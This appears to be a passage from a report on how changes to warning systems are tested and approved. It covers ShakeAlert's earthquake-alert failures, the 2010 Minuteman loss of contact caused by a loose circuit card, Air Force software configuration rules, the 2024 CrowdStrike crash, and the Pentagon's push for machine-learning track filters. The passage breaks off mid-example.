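In July 2019, two large earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. ShakeAlert gave no significant warning of the smaller one at the measured sites with strong shaking. In the larger one, only about 25 to 30 per cent of the places with strong shaking could have received a usable warning.

Delayed data were part of the problem, but the software also had a design flaw. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* that it relied too heavily on an algorithm called EPIC. EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of the fast initial waves at each station, but a large earthquake can keep growing for much longer. The estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if all the data had arrived on time.

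The replays had not exposed this. The large earthquakes in the suite came from years when there were far fewer stations, and the scores rewarded agreement with the official catalogue for small and moderate earthquakes. That emphasis had helped the developers achieve a very low rate of false alerts. But they had improved what the tests measured, and the tests hardly covered large earthquakes, for which the system mattered most.

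A nuclear warning system would face the same difficulty when its sensors are replaced. The Pave Paws radar in California replaced the one at Mount Hebo. Engineers might convert the October 1979 recording to the new radar's format, but they could not add measurements that the old radar didn't make. *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers in the Epic Earthquake Early Warning*, a conference abstract, describes the same limit for ShakeAlert, whose current network differs from the ones that recorded many of the test earthquakes.

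After Ridgecrest, the testers greatly expanded the suite with Japanese recordings and synthetic earthquakes. In the three main sets that McGuire and colleagues used, 1,652 of the 1,890 records of strong shaking came from Japan. The testers also added two measures. The first is the share of places with strong shaking that get at least ten seconds of warning. Developers could raise it by alerting everyone, so the second measure falls when alerts go to places where the shaking turns out to be weak. A new version should improve the first measure in some important category without making the second much worse.

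The developers had changed EPIC so that its estimates would grow faster, and tests on the larger suite showed that it now tended to overestimate magnitudes. They added a pause that limits alerts to places within 100 kilometres of the earthquake for the first five seconds. In May 2023 the first magnitude estimate for an earthquake at Prattville, California, was 6.4, but five seconds later it was 5.5. The pause kept unnecessary emergency messages from going to Sacramento.

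Some evidence suggests that the changes also improved warnings. In a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale in 2022, places with strong shaking got between 0 and 23 seconds of warning, much better than in the Ridgecrest earthquake of the same size. The two earthquakes differed in depth and station coverage, so the software explains only part of the improvement. ShakeAlert still produced no solution for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more at the edge of the network, according to Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*.

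### The false alert of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned the public of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The head of its operations team told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that this was the first completely false alert ShakeAlert had delivered, after just over six years of public alerts. Even if the software had never changed, six years without a false alert would have been compatible with an average of one every two years.

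USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to readings from five stations that the system misidentified as an earthquake. Three stations had a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up local noise in a city. Existing safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

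EPIC, which almost always makes the first detection, needs readings from at least four stations. This protects well against separate faults, which rarely coincide. But here a single fault supplied three of the readings, so only one more was needed.

The test suite already contained faulty channels, but this combination was apparently new. The 2018 replays also left out network delays and outages. USGS plans to change how the software recognises false triggers, and the 4 December recording would be an obvious addition to the suite.

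### Simulating an attack

Replaying recorded false alarms tests only whether new software reports attacks that aren't happening. Software that never reported anything would pass most of these tests, so the test library also needs examples of attacks. Recordings of test launches exist, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, and anyone planning one would try to make it unlike anything in the library.

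Testers therefore have to simulate one. Bell Laboratories, which led the engineering of Safeguard, an American missile defence system, relied on simulation throughout the project. Its *Management and Overall Approach* describes extensive efforts to check the simulations against real tests, many of them at Kwajalein in the Pacific. Data on how missile tanks break up proved vital to the project. Engineers analysed each test until they understood every failure or anomaly, and after making changes they allowed time for regression tests of the affected areas.

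This is Bell's account of its own work, and Safeguard never faced an attack. Still, checking simulations against real flights is sensible, because a simulation can contain the same mistakes as the detector. If programmers write both the detector and the simulated attack on the assumption that missiles will follow certain paths, the test will succeed even if that assumption is wrong.

Simulated attacks also need configuration control. If somebody edits a scenario between two tests, a difference in the results may come from the scenario and not the software. *Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) Simulation Support*, a 2016 U.S. Air Force solicitation, invited bids to produce simulated warning data for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command, NORAD and others. The contractor would have to provide configuration management for creating and maintaining the scenarios, and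 define quality control methods. The work was mainly for training and exercises, though it included some software testing, and the notice does not mention recordings of past false alarms.

Such a library also has to be kept separate from the live system, because it would be full of data designed to look like an attack. Data of that kind reached NORAD's displays in November 1979.

### Held-back cases and altered scenarios

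Developers who know the test cases can tune their software to them, often without meaning to. For example, someone could fix the October 1979 false alarm with a rule that fits only the rocket body involved, and the next rocket body would set off the same alarm. ShakeAlert's test data are public, so outsiders can check the results, but developers can also run every case in advance.

Testers can reduce this problem by holding some cases back, but a small library has few to spare. If they hide 20 of 60 cases, a clean result on the hidden ones is still consistent with a failure rate of 14 per cent. A hidden case also becomes much less useful once it has exposed a fault, because the developers need to know what went wrong to repair it. New events are the best replacements, as Ridgecrest was for ShakeAlert.

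Altering old recordings is an easier way to create new tests. For *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences*, Böse, Andrews and colleagues (2023) combined real recordings of pairs of earthquakes, shifting one by between 60 seconds earlier and 180 seconds later. They found that a foreshock close in time and place could make the system miss a large earthquake, a failure that might otherwise have appeared only in a real disaster. The team proposed adding 25 of its 73 scenarios to the standard test suite. Version 3 of ShakeAlert now lets a second algorithm issue some alerts by itself, partly to cope with earthquakes in quick succession.

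Warning testers could combine cases in the same way, for example by starting a simulated attack three minutes after the rocket body appears in the October 1979 case. That would partly address Hart and Goldwater's question about a real attack that began with stray signals. Altered cases are still limited by the variety of the recordings and by what the people altering them can imagine, and they add much less statistical evidence than new events.

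Recorded false alarms also leave out the crew's reactions. No replay of the software would have predicted how differently Strategic Air Command and NORAD responded in June 1980. Commanders can show recorded cases to duty officers in an exercise, but officers who know it is an exercise may stay calmer than they would during a real alarm, and each case can surprise them only once.

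## The October 2010 loss of contact with fifty Minuteman missiles

Replaying old recordings can test new software, but a system also changes when a technician replaces a part with an identical one. In October 2010, a replacement circuit card in an underground computer cut off an Air Force squadron in Wyoming from its fifty nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. This was a failure of command and monitoring rather than a false warning, since no sensor had reported an attack, and it did not come from a software release. The Air Force had seen the same kind of fault twelve years earlier but had not made all of the recommended corrections.

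### Forty-five minutes without contact

The 319th Missile Squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base had fifty Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear force, and five underground launch control centres. Each missile normally sent the centres continuous reports on its condition. Early on Saturday 23 October the reports stopped, and the crews' computers listed the missiles as "down".

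VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* gives the most detailed account of that night, drawing on emails, internal reports and telephone transcripts. Jules Zacher, a Philadelphia lawyer, published these records. His group, Speaking Truth to Power, also sued the military for information about the incident, Courthouse News reported. Shortly before 2 a.m. a lieutenant telephoned a support centre, said he had no idea what was happening, and ended the call. At 3:17 a.m. an officer woke a colonel and assured him that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead". If both times come from the same clock, the crews had probably restored contact before the colonel learned of the problem.

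It took some time to establish what had stopped working. *Out of Control* (2010), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, repeated early press reports that blamed a power failure and suggested that the silos' intrusion alarms had been affected. An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, denied that the base had lost power and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews had several safety, security and command systems throughout. The best later account is Borja's peer-reviewed article *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (2020), which cites the Air Force's own analysis. The table combines these accounts.

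| Function | During the outage |
|---|---|
| Status reports from the missiles | Lost at all five centres |
| Commands from the centres to the missiles | Lost |
| The centres' signal blocking launch commands from aircraft | Lost |
| Launch by radio from an aircraft | Available |
| Silo security | Cameras worked; intrusion alarms disputed |

Both views of silo security may be right. An alarm that reports over the same cable as the missile would have been cut off with it, but cameras and guards would not. Crews could see on the cameras that the missiles were still in their silos. The Air Force also sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage (Pessin, 2010, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*).

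### Five centres sharing one network

Each centre is normally responsible for ten missiles, but it can reach all fifty over buried cables. If an attack destroys one centre, another can take over its missiles. The centres share the network, so they have to take turns querying the missiles. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) gives the official explanation that one centre transmitted in the wrong time slot. Thomas compared the result to fifty people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

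In an example with invented numbers, each of the five centres has two seconds to transmit in a ten-second cycle. If one centre transmits a second late because its clock is slow, it interferes with the next centre for one second, and the other three can work normally. If it transmits through the whole cycle, it interferes with all four. A missile that receives two queries at once can read neither and does not answer. A centre that gets no answer then lists the missile as down, although nothing is wrong with the missile or the cable.

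The 2010 fault must have been closer to the second kind, since all five centres lost contact. Borja writes that the centres also take turns establishing communication with each other and that the faulty centre jammed this channel. The shared network protected the squadron against the loss of a centre, but it also let one centre block communication from the other four. Five separate lines would have confined the fault to ten missiles, but any centre's failure would then have left its ten missiles without a ground crew.

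John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told a panel that he had lost contact with a single missile three or four times in 300 day-long shifts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Separate faults that rare would almost never affect fifty missiles at once, so the cause had to be something the missiles shared. The crews took about 45 minutes to find it (Roosevelt's *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident* puts the outage at 46). They switched control of all fifty missiles to one centre. Normal monitoring returned once they had isolated the faulty centre and shut it down, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

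Four centres were soon back on the network. The fifth stayed offline while teams from Warren and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah tried to reproduce the fault. The Air Force thus avoided the mistake NORAD made in June 1980, when it left the suspect equipment connected to Strategic Air Command during a similar experiment.

### The circuit card

Four days after the incident, Thomas was still unsure of the cause. "It could be the part, it could be the way that it was installed," he said in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2010), adding that the problem might be how the part was queried. The Air Force finished its technical analysis, whose title gives the faulty centre as B-01, on 15 November. The investigators blamed a single card that was not fully seated in its slot.

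Accounts differ on the size of the gap and, more importantly, on when it opened. Burns (2013), in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, quotes the analysis and gives the gap as an eighth of an inch, about three millimetres, while VICE News gives half that. According to VICE News, a maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours before the missiles went offline, and either he had not pushed it in properly or slight vibrations later worked it loose.

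The repair apparently worked for ten hours, so a technician who fitted the card, switched on the computer and saw normal readings would have concluded that it had succeeded. A day-long test with the centre isolated from the network might have exposed the fault before it affected other centres, provided that somebody monitored what the centre was transmitting. The squadron could evidently operate with four centres for a day, because it did so for longer than that after the incident. But isolating a centre for a day after every repair would leave the squadron with less protection against the loss of another, and the test would still miss a card that came loose on the second day.

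### The recommendations of 1998

The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar," and VICE News found two precedents in the records. On 5 June 1998, a whole squadron's launch sites briefly dropped out of monitoring while technicians installed new cards in a computer at one of the bases. It happened again on 28 August. Thomas said that similar faults had occurred in the late 1990s at Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. These were presumably the same two incidents.

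An Air Force team investigated in September 1998 and traced the problem to a loose card. It recommended changing how cards are installed and looking into hardware changes. One recommendation was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any, since a card that sticks up by even a sixteenth of an inch will keep the straightedge from lying flat. According to the 2010 analysis, some of the recommendations "were never implemented", and the straightedge check might have prevented the outage.

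The investigators were right to write "might", because a ten-second check would have found the gap if the technician left it, but not if vibration opened it hours later.

Borja adds that the loose card of 1998 was a different card in the same type of computer. That may help explain the neglect, because people who remember a problem with one card may not think of it when they replace another. But a straightedge tests every card in the row at once. The people who replaced the card at Warren in 2010 worked without this check, which the Air Force had written down twelve years earlier. It is unclear whether Malmstrom and Minot had adopted it, so the Air Force either failed to extend the check to the rest of its missile bases or failed to adopt it anywhere.

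A proper configuration control system would have made this harder. Each recommendation would have become a change request with an owner, and the board would have approved it for every base or recorded why not. An auditor could then have asked each base for proof that it had changed its procedure.

### Maintenance as a change to the baseline

Routine replacement of parts, such as swapping a card for another of the same type, is an obvious candidate for the exemptions that NIST allows, since convening a board for every card would be unreasonable. But a repair that needs no new approval can still go wrong, and verification is a separate step from approval.

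The repair at Warren could have passed an audit of the paperwork. As far as public accounts show, the technician put the right card in the right slot, so the part numbers would have matched the approved record. The installed hardware differed from its baseline only in the card's position, which was off by a few millimetres. To find that difference, somebody had to inspect the equipment, as the Air Force's auditors did with NORAD's wiring in 1980, and the baseline had to specify how far the card should go into its slot and how to check it.

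In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on repairs, according to Borja. It added mechanical hardware to ensure that technicians installed cards properly and that the cards stayed in place. The hardware addresses both explanations of the gap, whereas a straightedge addresses only one. The Air Force also updated the operations software and added equipment to detect jamming on the line between the centres. That equipment should help a crew find the centre causing the jamming in less than 45 minutes, though it does not prevent a loose card.

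These repairs are sensible, but it would be hard to prove from experience that they worked. The missile force went twelve years after August 1998 without a publicly known repeat, even though some of the recommendations had not yet been carried out. A similar period without a repeat after 2011 would therefore be weak evidence that the new hardware works. A better test would be to deliberately leave cards loose in a test computer and check whether the equipment detects every one.

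Some people would rather replace the old computers, and spare parts for them are becoming hard to find. Andrew Futter, a specialist in nuclear cybersecurity at the University of Leicester, warned in VICE News that repairs as simple as pushing a card back in might not be possible with modern equipment. New equipment also brings new faults. Borja cites 2015 tests of a new family of satellite terminals, in which some nuclear emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all.

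### Official assurances

The Pentagon's spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that the incident was "not a significant disruption", and the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials also said there had been no possibility of an accidental launch. The Air Force, the Joint Staff and Strategic Command began a review that they expected to take months, according to Scully's *Probe Into ICBM Glitch To Take Months*. Noonan called the failure "a very serious reliability issue".

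The claim about launching is credible because the missiles could still receive orders by radio from the Airborne Launch Control System, an aircraft that serves as a backup if the ground centres are destroyed. But the radio link is also the reason for concern, because the ground centres normally transmit a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from the air, and they could not send it during the outage. The crews had therefore lost a means of stopping a launch.

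An impostor would still have needed a valid launch command. Borja notes that arming, targeting and launching a missile takes many separate codes, that the crews do not hold all of them, and that the President's code reportedly exists only in physical form. The impostor would also have had to be ready to transmit during an unforeseen 45-minute period. An unauthorised launch was so extremely unlikely, but the official assurances left out the fact that one barrier to it had failed.

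### Blair's concerns and the classified review

Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, did not dispute the loose-card explanation, but he was more worried about a fault that an outsider could cause on purpose. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he wrote that the White House had at first considered it possible that hackers were responsible. Even after the Air Force found the card, President Obama ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. According to Blair, they discovered that internet connections at the Minuteman silos could have let hackers interfere with the missiles' guidance. In another reprint, *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, he also called for better control of the nuclear supply chain, which includes replacement circuit cards.

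The investigators' 88-page report, "Red Domino", is dated December 2011 and was still classified when Borja wrote. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote it, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". General James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, said a year-long study, possibly the same one, had found Minuteman "invulnerable" to anyone trying to get into its command and control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Secure*. But he also told senators that his command had closed gaps in supporting systems.

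Kowalski's testimony may reconcile Blair's account with the official one. VICE News describes the missile network as completely separate from the internet, which contradicts Blair unless he meant the connections of supporting equipment at the silos. If he did, Morris's statement that the command system was clean would be compatible with Blair's that the missiles were vulnerable. They would still disagree about how serious the weakness was, since Blair claimed that an attacker could have used it to disable missiles, though he did not claim that anyone could have launched them.

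The review covered only the land-based missiles. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that nobody had yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal.

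## How changes are approved now and the push for faster releases

Public documents show that two commands must agree before anyone changes the American warning system, officially called the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system. The main rulebook, NORAD Instruction 10-3, covers the system's mission integrity, change control and test control, but it is apparently unpublished. 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017), an instruction for the Air Force units that then ran the warning radars, lists the rulebook with the date 9 September 2011. It also lists a Strategic Command instruction, 534-22, issued in March 2011 under the same title. The wing reproduced neither, but the shared title suggests that the two commands wrote matching rules.

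### Approval and certification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) sets out the division of authority most clearly. The head of Strategic Command and the head of NORAD's American element must review and approve any new or modified hardware or software in the warning system. This applies to anything that connects to the system, so the owner of an outside data feed needs their approval too.

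Strategic Command alone then certifies the change, and it can later withdraw the certificate. The charter does not define certification, but elsewhere it uses the word for permission to put a system into operational use. Strategic Command must also test the warning system end to end every year.

The charter sets a different process for systems that carry launch orders, in which the Defense Information Systems Agency reviews test results and makes a recommendation, and the Joint Staff's operations directorate decides. The charter gives nobody outside Strategic Command a similar role in certifying warning systems, though the agency reviews test plans for new nuclear command systems generally. Strategic Command would carry out a nuclear strike, so NORAD's share in approving warning systems preserves some of the separation between warning and response that Hart and Goldwater wanted.

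According to Hayes, the boards below the commanders controlled procedures and architecture in 2011 under three further instructions, including 534-22. An office in Strategic Command also certified the data from the infrared satellites. This was sensible, because a ground station can change what it sends even if the computers receiving it stay the same.

The instructions are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell who sits on the boards, which tests a change must pass, or who can approve an urgent repair at night. The rules may also have changed since the Space Force, founded in December 2019, took over the radars and satellites.

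### A software change at a radar

The wing's instruction describes how a change was tested at a radar site in 2017. After correcting a fault in the radar's software, for example, engineers first filled in a worksheet listing the test's procedures, objectives, people and equipment. The sites had to receive the worksheet at least six weeks before any test in category A or B, the two categories the instruction names. Each site had five working days to comment on how the test would affect its work, and the squadron commander or a senior officer decided whether the unit would take part. A scheduler then looked for a time to run the test, giving first priority to full missile warning coverage.

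On the day of the test, the testers had to contact the site at least an hour before the start, or the site cancelled the test. The site asked the controlling command centre for initial approval 30 minutes before the start and final approval five minutes before. The centre could postpone the work or call the radar back into service, so every request stated how long that return would take.

These rules mainly protect the radar's availability. They ensure that people know when a radar is busy and can get it back, but they set no standard for deciding whether the new software is good enough. If one exists, it is presumably in the unpublished rulebook.

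The 10th squadron also had permission to run a "Mass Raid tape" every other Wednesday to verify its system. This is a useful regression test, but it puts data like those of November 1979 into a working radar site, so it depends on the test controls introduced after that incident.

### Software closer to the weapons

The public rules for two systems closer to the weapons describe in more detail what happens after a test. The older set is the U.S. Air Force's *Strategic Automated Command Control System-Data Transmission Subsystem (SACCS-DTS) Software Configuration Management* (1997), which covered a network that gave commanders information for directing the nuclear forces. Any user could request a change. A board of developers, managers and users decided on major modifications, and a separate team handled minor corrections.

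Sorting changes this way saves time, but a small change can have large effects. In the invented example of the duplicate filter, the longer window would probably have counted as a minor correction.

Programmers marked every line they added or altered with a control number, a record that helps investigators find what changed. It would have helped less with the Patriot's clock problem, which apparently came from lines that programmers should have changed but didn't.

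Approved software went out on diskettes in packages sealed with special tape, which the sites inspected on arrival. Sites stored old versions separately so that nobody would load one by mistake. In an emergency, the programmers could bypass the normal procedure, preferably for a single change. If that change was still needed, they had to include it in the next regular release so that it didn't stay outside the normal procedure.

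The strictest public rules are in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026). A change starts with an impact statement from the programme's manager, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, and officials decide whether it affects the system's nuclear certification. Software that commands or targets the missiles then goes through these steps:

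1. While the developers are still writing the program, an independent contractor looks for any way it could contribute to a nuclear safety violation, such as an unauthorised launch.
2. Testers run it in realistic conditions at Vandenberg in California or Hill in Utah.
3. The Air Force Safety Center decides whether the design is safe to use with nuclear weapons.
4. After a bit-for-bit comparison, presumably to confirm that the contractor analysed the same program, nobody may handle the software alone until it is decertified or destroyed.
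5. Global Strike Command's operations and safety staffs give final approval, and its command centre sends out a deployment order.
6. Each missile unit checks the delivered version against two official registers before loading it.

A unit that loads the wrong version must replace it as soon as possible, report the mistake, and consider taking the affected missile off alert or handing its control to another launch centre.

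Warning software could use most of these steps, but the independent analysis would also have to look for missed detections. The contractor who does that analysis looks for unsafe actions, which do not include a missile failing to launch.

Targeting data are approved differently. A program called MERGER, which is not nuclear-certified, produces the databases for the missile sites. A second program, QUICK, is certified and checks those databases. Certifying the checker takes less work than certifying everything that produces data, and it is safe as long as the checker's assumptions are right.

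### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024 a checking program built on a wrong assumption let through a CrowdStrike file that crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself. But CrowdStrike also sent frequent data files specifying what Falcon should look for, and these went to all customers at once.

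CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root cause analysis in August 2024. One type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them:

```
Rule format:     fields 1 to 21
Falcon supplies: values 1 to 20
Earlier rules:   field 21 accepts anything, so Falcon never reads value 21
New rule:        field 21 must match, so Falcon tries to read value 21
```

The mismatch had been in the program since February and did no harm until 19 July, when CrowdStrike released a rule that used the last field. Falcon read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because the checker was also written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier rules of the same type had worked, which made the staff overconfident.

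Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than one per cent of those in use. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they restarted, so they could not receive the correction and technicians had to delete the file by hand. A rollback may not work if the broken machine has to download the fix itself.

CrowdStrike added checks on the number of fields. It now sends new data files to a small group first instead of to everyone at once, and releases them more widely only if no problems appear. Customers can choose how soon to receive them.

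For attack warning, the equivalent data include missile signatures, detection thresholds and lists of known satellites. The Joint Chiefs' 2007 charter requires approval for changes to "hardware or software" and does not mention data. Strategic Command may well count a new missile signature as a software change, but the public rules do not specify this.

Releasing updates in stages would help less with attack warning than it does with office computers. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to one customer machine in a thousand, thousands of crashes would have exposed the fault within minutes. A warning system has only a few command posts and ground stations. Hayes reports that two satellite ground stations could run side by side with only one in charge, so a crew could update the backup first. That would reveal a crash, but probably not a fault that appears only when sunlight reflects off high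 clouds. A fault that hides real launches might give no sign.

### FORGE and frequent delivery

The Space Force is replacing the ground software for its warning satellites with Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a system designed for frequent updates. *Acquiring Minds Episode 14* (Fountaine, Isler and Kane, 2026), a short official video, says FORGE is meant to provide early missile warning and attack notification to American forces and their allies.

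SpaceWar reports that the government holds competitions for separate parts of FORGE instead of buying the whole system from one supplier. The company SciTec won the job of processing warning data in August 2022, after a year-long competition, and later won two more parts. The Space Force accepted the second delivery for operations on 23 September 2025. SciTec says it now delivers improvements continuously and that its software uses machine learning.

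The inputs are changing as well. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports the maker's announcement that FORGE has taken in data from a wide-view satellite launched in 2022. *Ground system for missile warning satellites* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Kratos has a $446.8 million agreement for ground systems that will connect older and newer equipment with FORGE. Separate parts are easier to replace, but somebody has to control the connections between them. The lack of an overall design caused much of the trouble at Cheyenne Mountain in the 1980s.

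Teams that make frequent software releases rely on automated testing. Whenever a programmer submits a change, a server rebuilds the program and reruns the tests, which may take minutes instead of weeks. These teams also seek continuing security authorisation. Traditionally, an official approves a system's security for up to three years, and a major change can trigger another review. With continuing authorisation, the official approves the team's methods and monitoring, and the team can release new versions without a new security review each time.

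Security authorisation is different from Strategic Command's certificate, because it means that a system is acceptably protected against intruders. A secure system can still produce false warnings, for example by identifying the moon as a missile. It is unclear how SciTec's continuous improvements fit with a rule that two commanders approve every modification. If the software changed weekly, they would have to approve 52 changes a year. The commanders may have approved some kinds of change in advance, or SciTec may finish improvements continuously while the commands put them into service in batches.

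### Orders to move faster

Pentagon leaders want much more software delivered this way. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of purchasing rules, the preferred route for software in weapons and business systems. Under these rules, programmes should deliver usable software at least once a year. His January 2026 AI strategy set a target of making AI companies' newest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. That target covers general-purpose models, not launch detectors, but it leaves very little time for testing.

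Despite these orders, GAO found in its 2026 annual assessment of weapon programmes that most had yet to fully adopt the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough functions to be useful. Earlier reforms meant to speed up delivery had left slow, linear development in place.

The Space Development Agency, which is building a large group of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and to replace each batch about five years after launch. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for overestimating how ready critical parts were, which led to unplanned work and delays.

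An internal report of January 2026 was harsher, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The report blamed a strategy that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance" and said there was a high probability that engineers would discover mission-critical defects only in orbit. The agency paused in 2025, partly to apply lessons from its first satellites. Building in batches let it do so with 42 of a planned 154 satellites in orbit. But engineers cannot replace a faulty part in orbit the way they can restore an old version of a program.

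Testers may also struggle to keep pace. In January 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) said that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI and cyber warfare, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office warned that shortfalls in test resources compromise the Pentagon's capacity to test and field effective systems, and listed missile defence and cyber among the gaps. The office has an interest in asking for more resources, but its complaint matters because frequent releases increase the number of tests.

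### Small frequent changes or rare large ones

The main argument for small changes is that they are easier to understand and undo. Suppose each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of containing a harmful fault that the tests miss. A release with 20 changes has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one such fault, and engineers must search all 20 changes to find it. Releasing the changes separately does not alter the expected number of faults, but when something goes wrong, engineers know which change to check first.

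Waiting is also dangerous because an adversary can deploy a new missile or find a security hole at any time, and a correction can arrive too late, as it did at Dhahran. Large projects can fail completely too. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a new ground control system for the GPS satellites took more than 13 years and $7 billion before the Space Force canceled it. Chomsky's *U.S. Space Force cancels $6.27 billion GPS ground system program after delays* gives a lower cost and dates the decision to 17 April 2026.

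One argument for rare releases is that a full test takes a long time. If it takes six weeks and only one test can run at a time, 20 separate releases need 120 weeks of testing, while one combined release needs six. Teams that release often must test less each time or automate the tests. If a quick test doubled the chance of missing a fault from 2 to 4 per cent, the 20 changes would contain twice as many undetected faults on average.

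Frequent releases also leave little time to gather evidence about each version, and a week or two without a false alarm is almost no evidence that the false alarm rate is low. Supporters of frequent release can point out that most of the evidence from earlier versions still applies if successive versions are nearly the same and the changed part cannot affect the rest of the system. Nobody could safely assume that a change would have no wider effect on 427M, where four functions shared a processor.

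Small changes can also add up. If ten releases each increase false alarms by 5 per cent, each may look acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they increase false alarms by 63 per cent. Testers can catch this by comparing every new version with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

Frequent release suits the parts of a warning system that engineers can isolate and quickly restore, such as maintenance tools. For detection logic, it is better to keep each change small but put it into service only after the full set of tests. Programmers can still run automated tests every day to find most mistakes before the slow tests begin. Waiting for the full set will sometimes delay a useful correction, so the commands also need an emergency route like the one in the 1997 rules, with a way to restore the previous version at each site without using the network.

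## What retraining does to a learned detector

Engineers like small software changes partly because they can see exactly what each one altered. They lose that advantage when they retrain a learned detector, because its decision rule consists of parameters fitted to examples, and retraining can change all of them at once. Retraining can also improve average accuracy while introducing mistakes that the old version did not make.

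### Machine learning in missile warning in 2026

There is no public evidence that a learned detector decides whether the United States is under attack. The published claims concern earlier steps, mainly separating real missile tracks from false ones.

The only claim that such software is in service comes from its maker. When the Space Force accepted FORGE's second delivery, SciTec (2025) announced that the new processing had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and made the system much more sensitive. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, and Space Operations Command, which runs it, did not mention machine learning in their own statements. SciTec may well be right, but its phrase could mean anything from cleaning up images to classifying missiles. Space Systems Command says operators still provide the warning messages.

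More is public about the False Track Reduction using Machine Learning project. Sodders (2023) reports in an official article, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, that Space Force personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. That implies only about five real events a month, which seems low given the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so the two figures may count different things.

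The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. The evidence that it keeps every real event may be weak. If the recordings contained real events in the usual proportion, there were only about 83 of them, and by the 3/n rule the filter could still discard as many as one real event in 28. The evidence is stronger if the study included extra real tracks, but Sodders does not give the number of real tracks.

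It is also unclear what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders writes that the aim is to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the developer, said in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that the system would present a doubtful track to an operator to decide. If the filter only labels tracks, it can cause a missed detection only when an operator trusts a wrong label, but if it hides them, operators have no chance to catch its mistakes.

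The Space Force expected to accept the filter by March 2025. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated web page, calls the filter a "concept" and promises a 70 per cent reduction. No public source appears to confirm that it entered service.

Other work is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026), SciTec's parent company, announced an Air Force research contract to run deep learning (many-layered neural networks) on small processors that detect and track targets. By 2020, a Missile Defense Agency project listed by InKnowVation had shown that machine learning could reduce the effect of harmless objects on radars, but only on a "surrogate problem".

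In the most ambitious plan, the Pentagon has requested bids, due on 24 September 2026, for software that would combine sensor feeds and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the alerts could support human analysts or "automated workflows". The request covers tracking space and missile threats in general, and does not show that anyone intends to automate the judgement that a nuclear attack is under way.

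### Why reviewers cannot read the difference

In a conventional program, a reviewer can ask what a changed number does. This is also possible in a very small learned detector. Suppose that one scores each object by its brightness and speed, and reports any object that scores above 1:

```
old score = 2.0 × brightness + 1.0 × speed − 3.0
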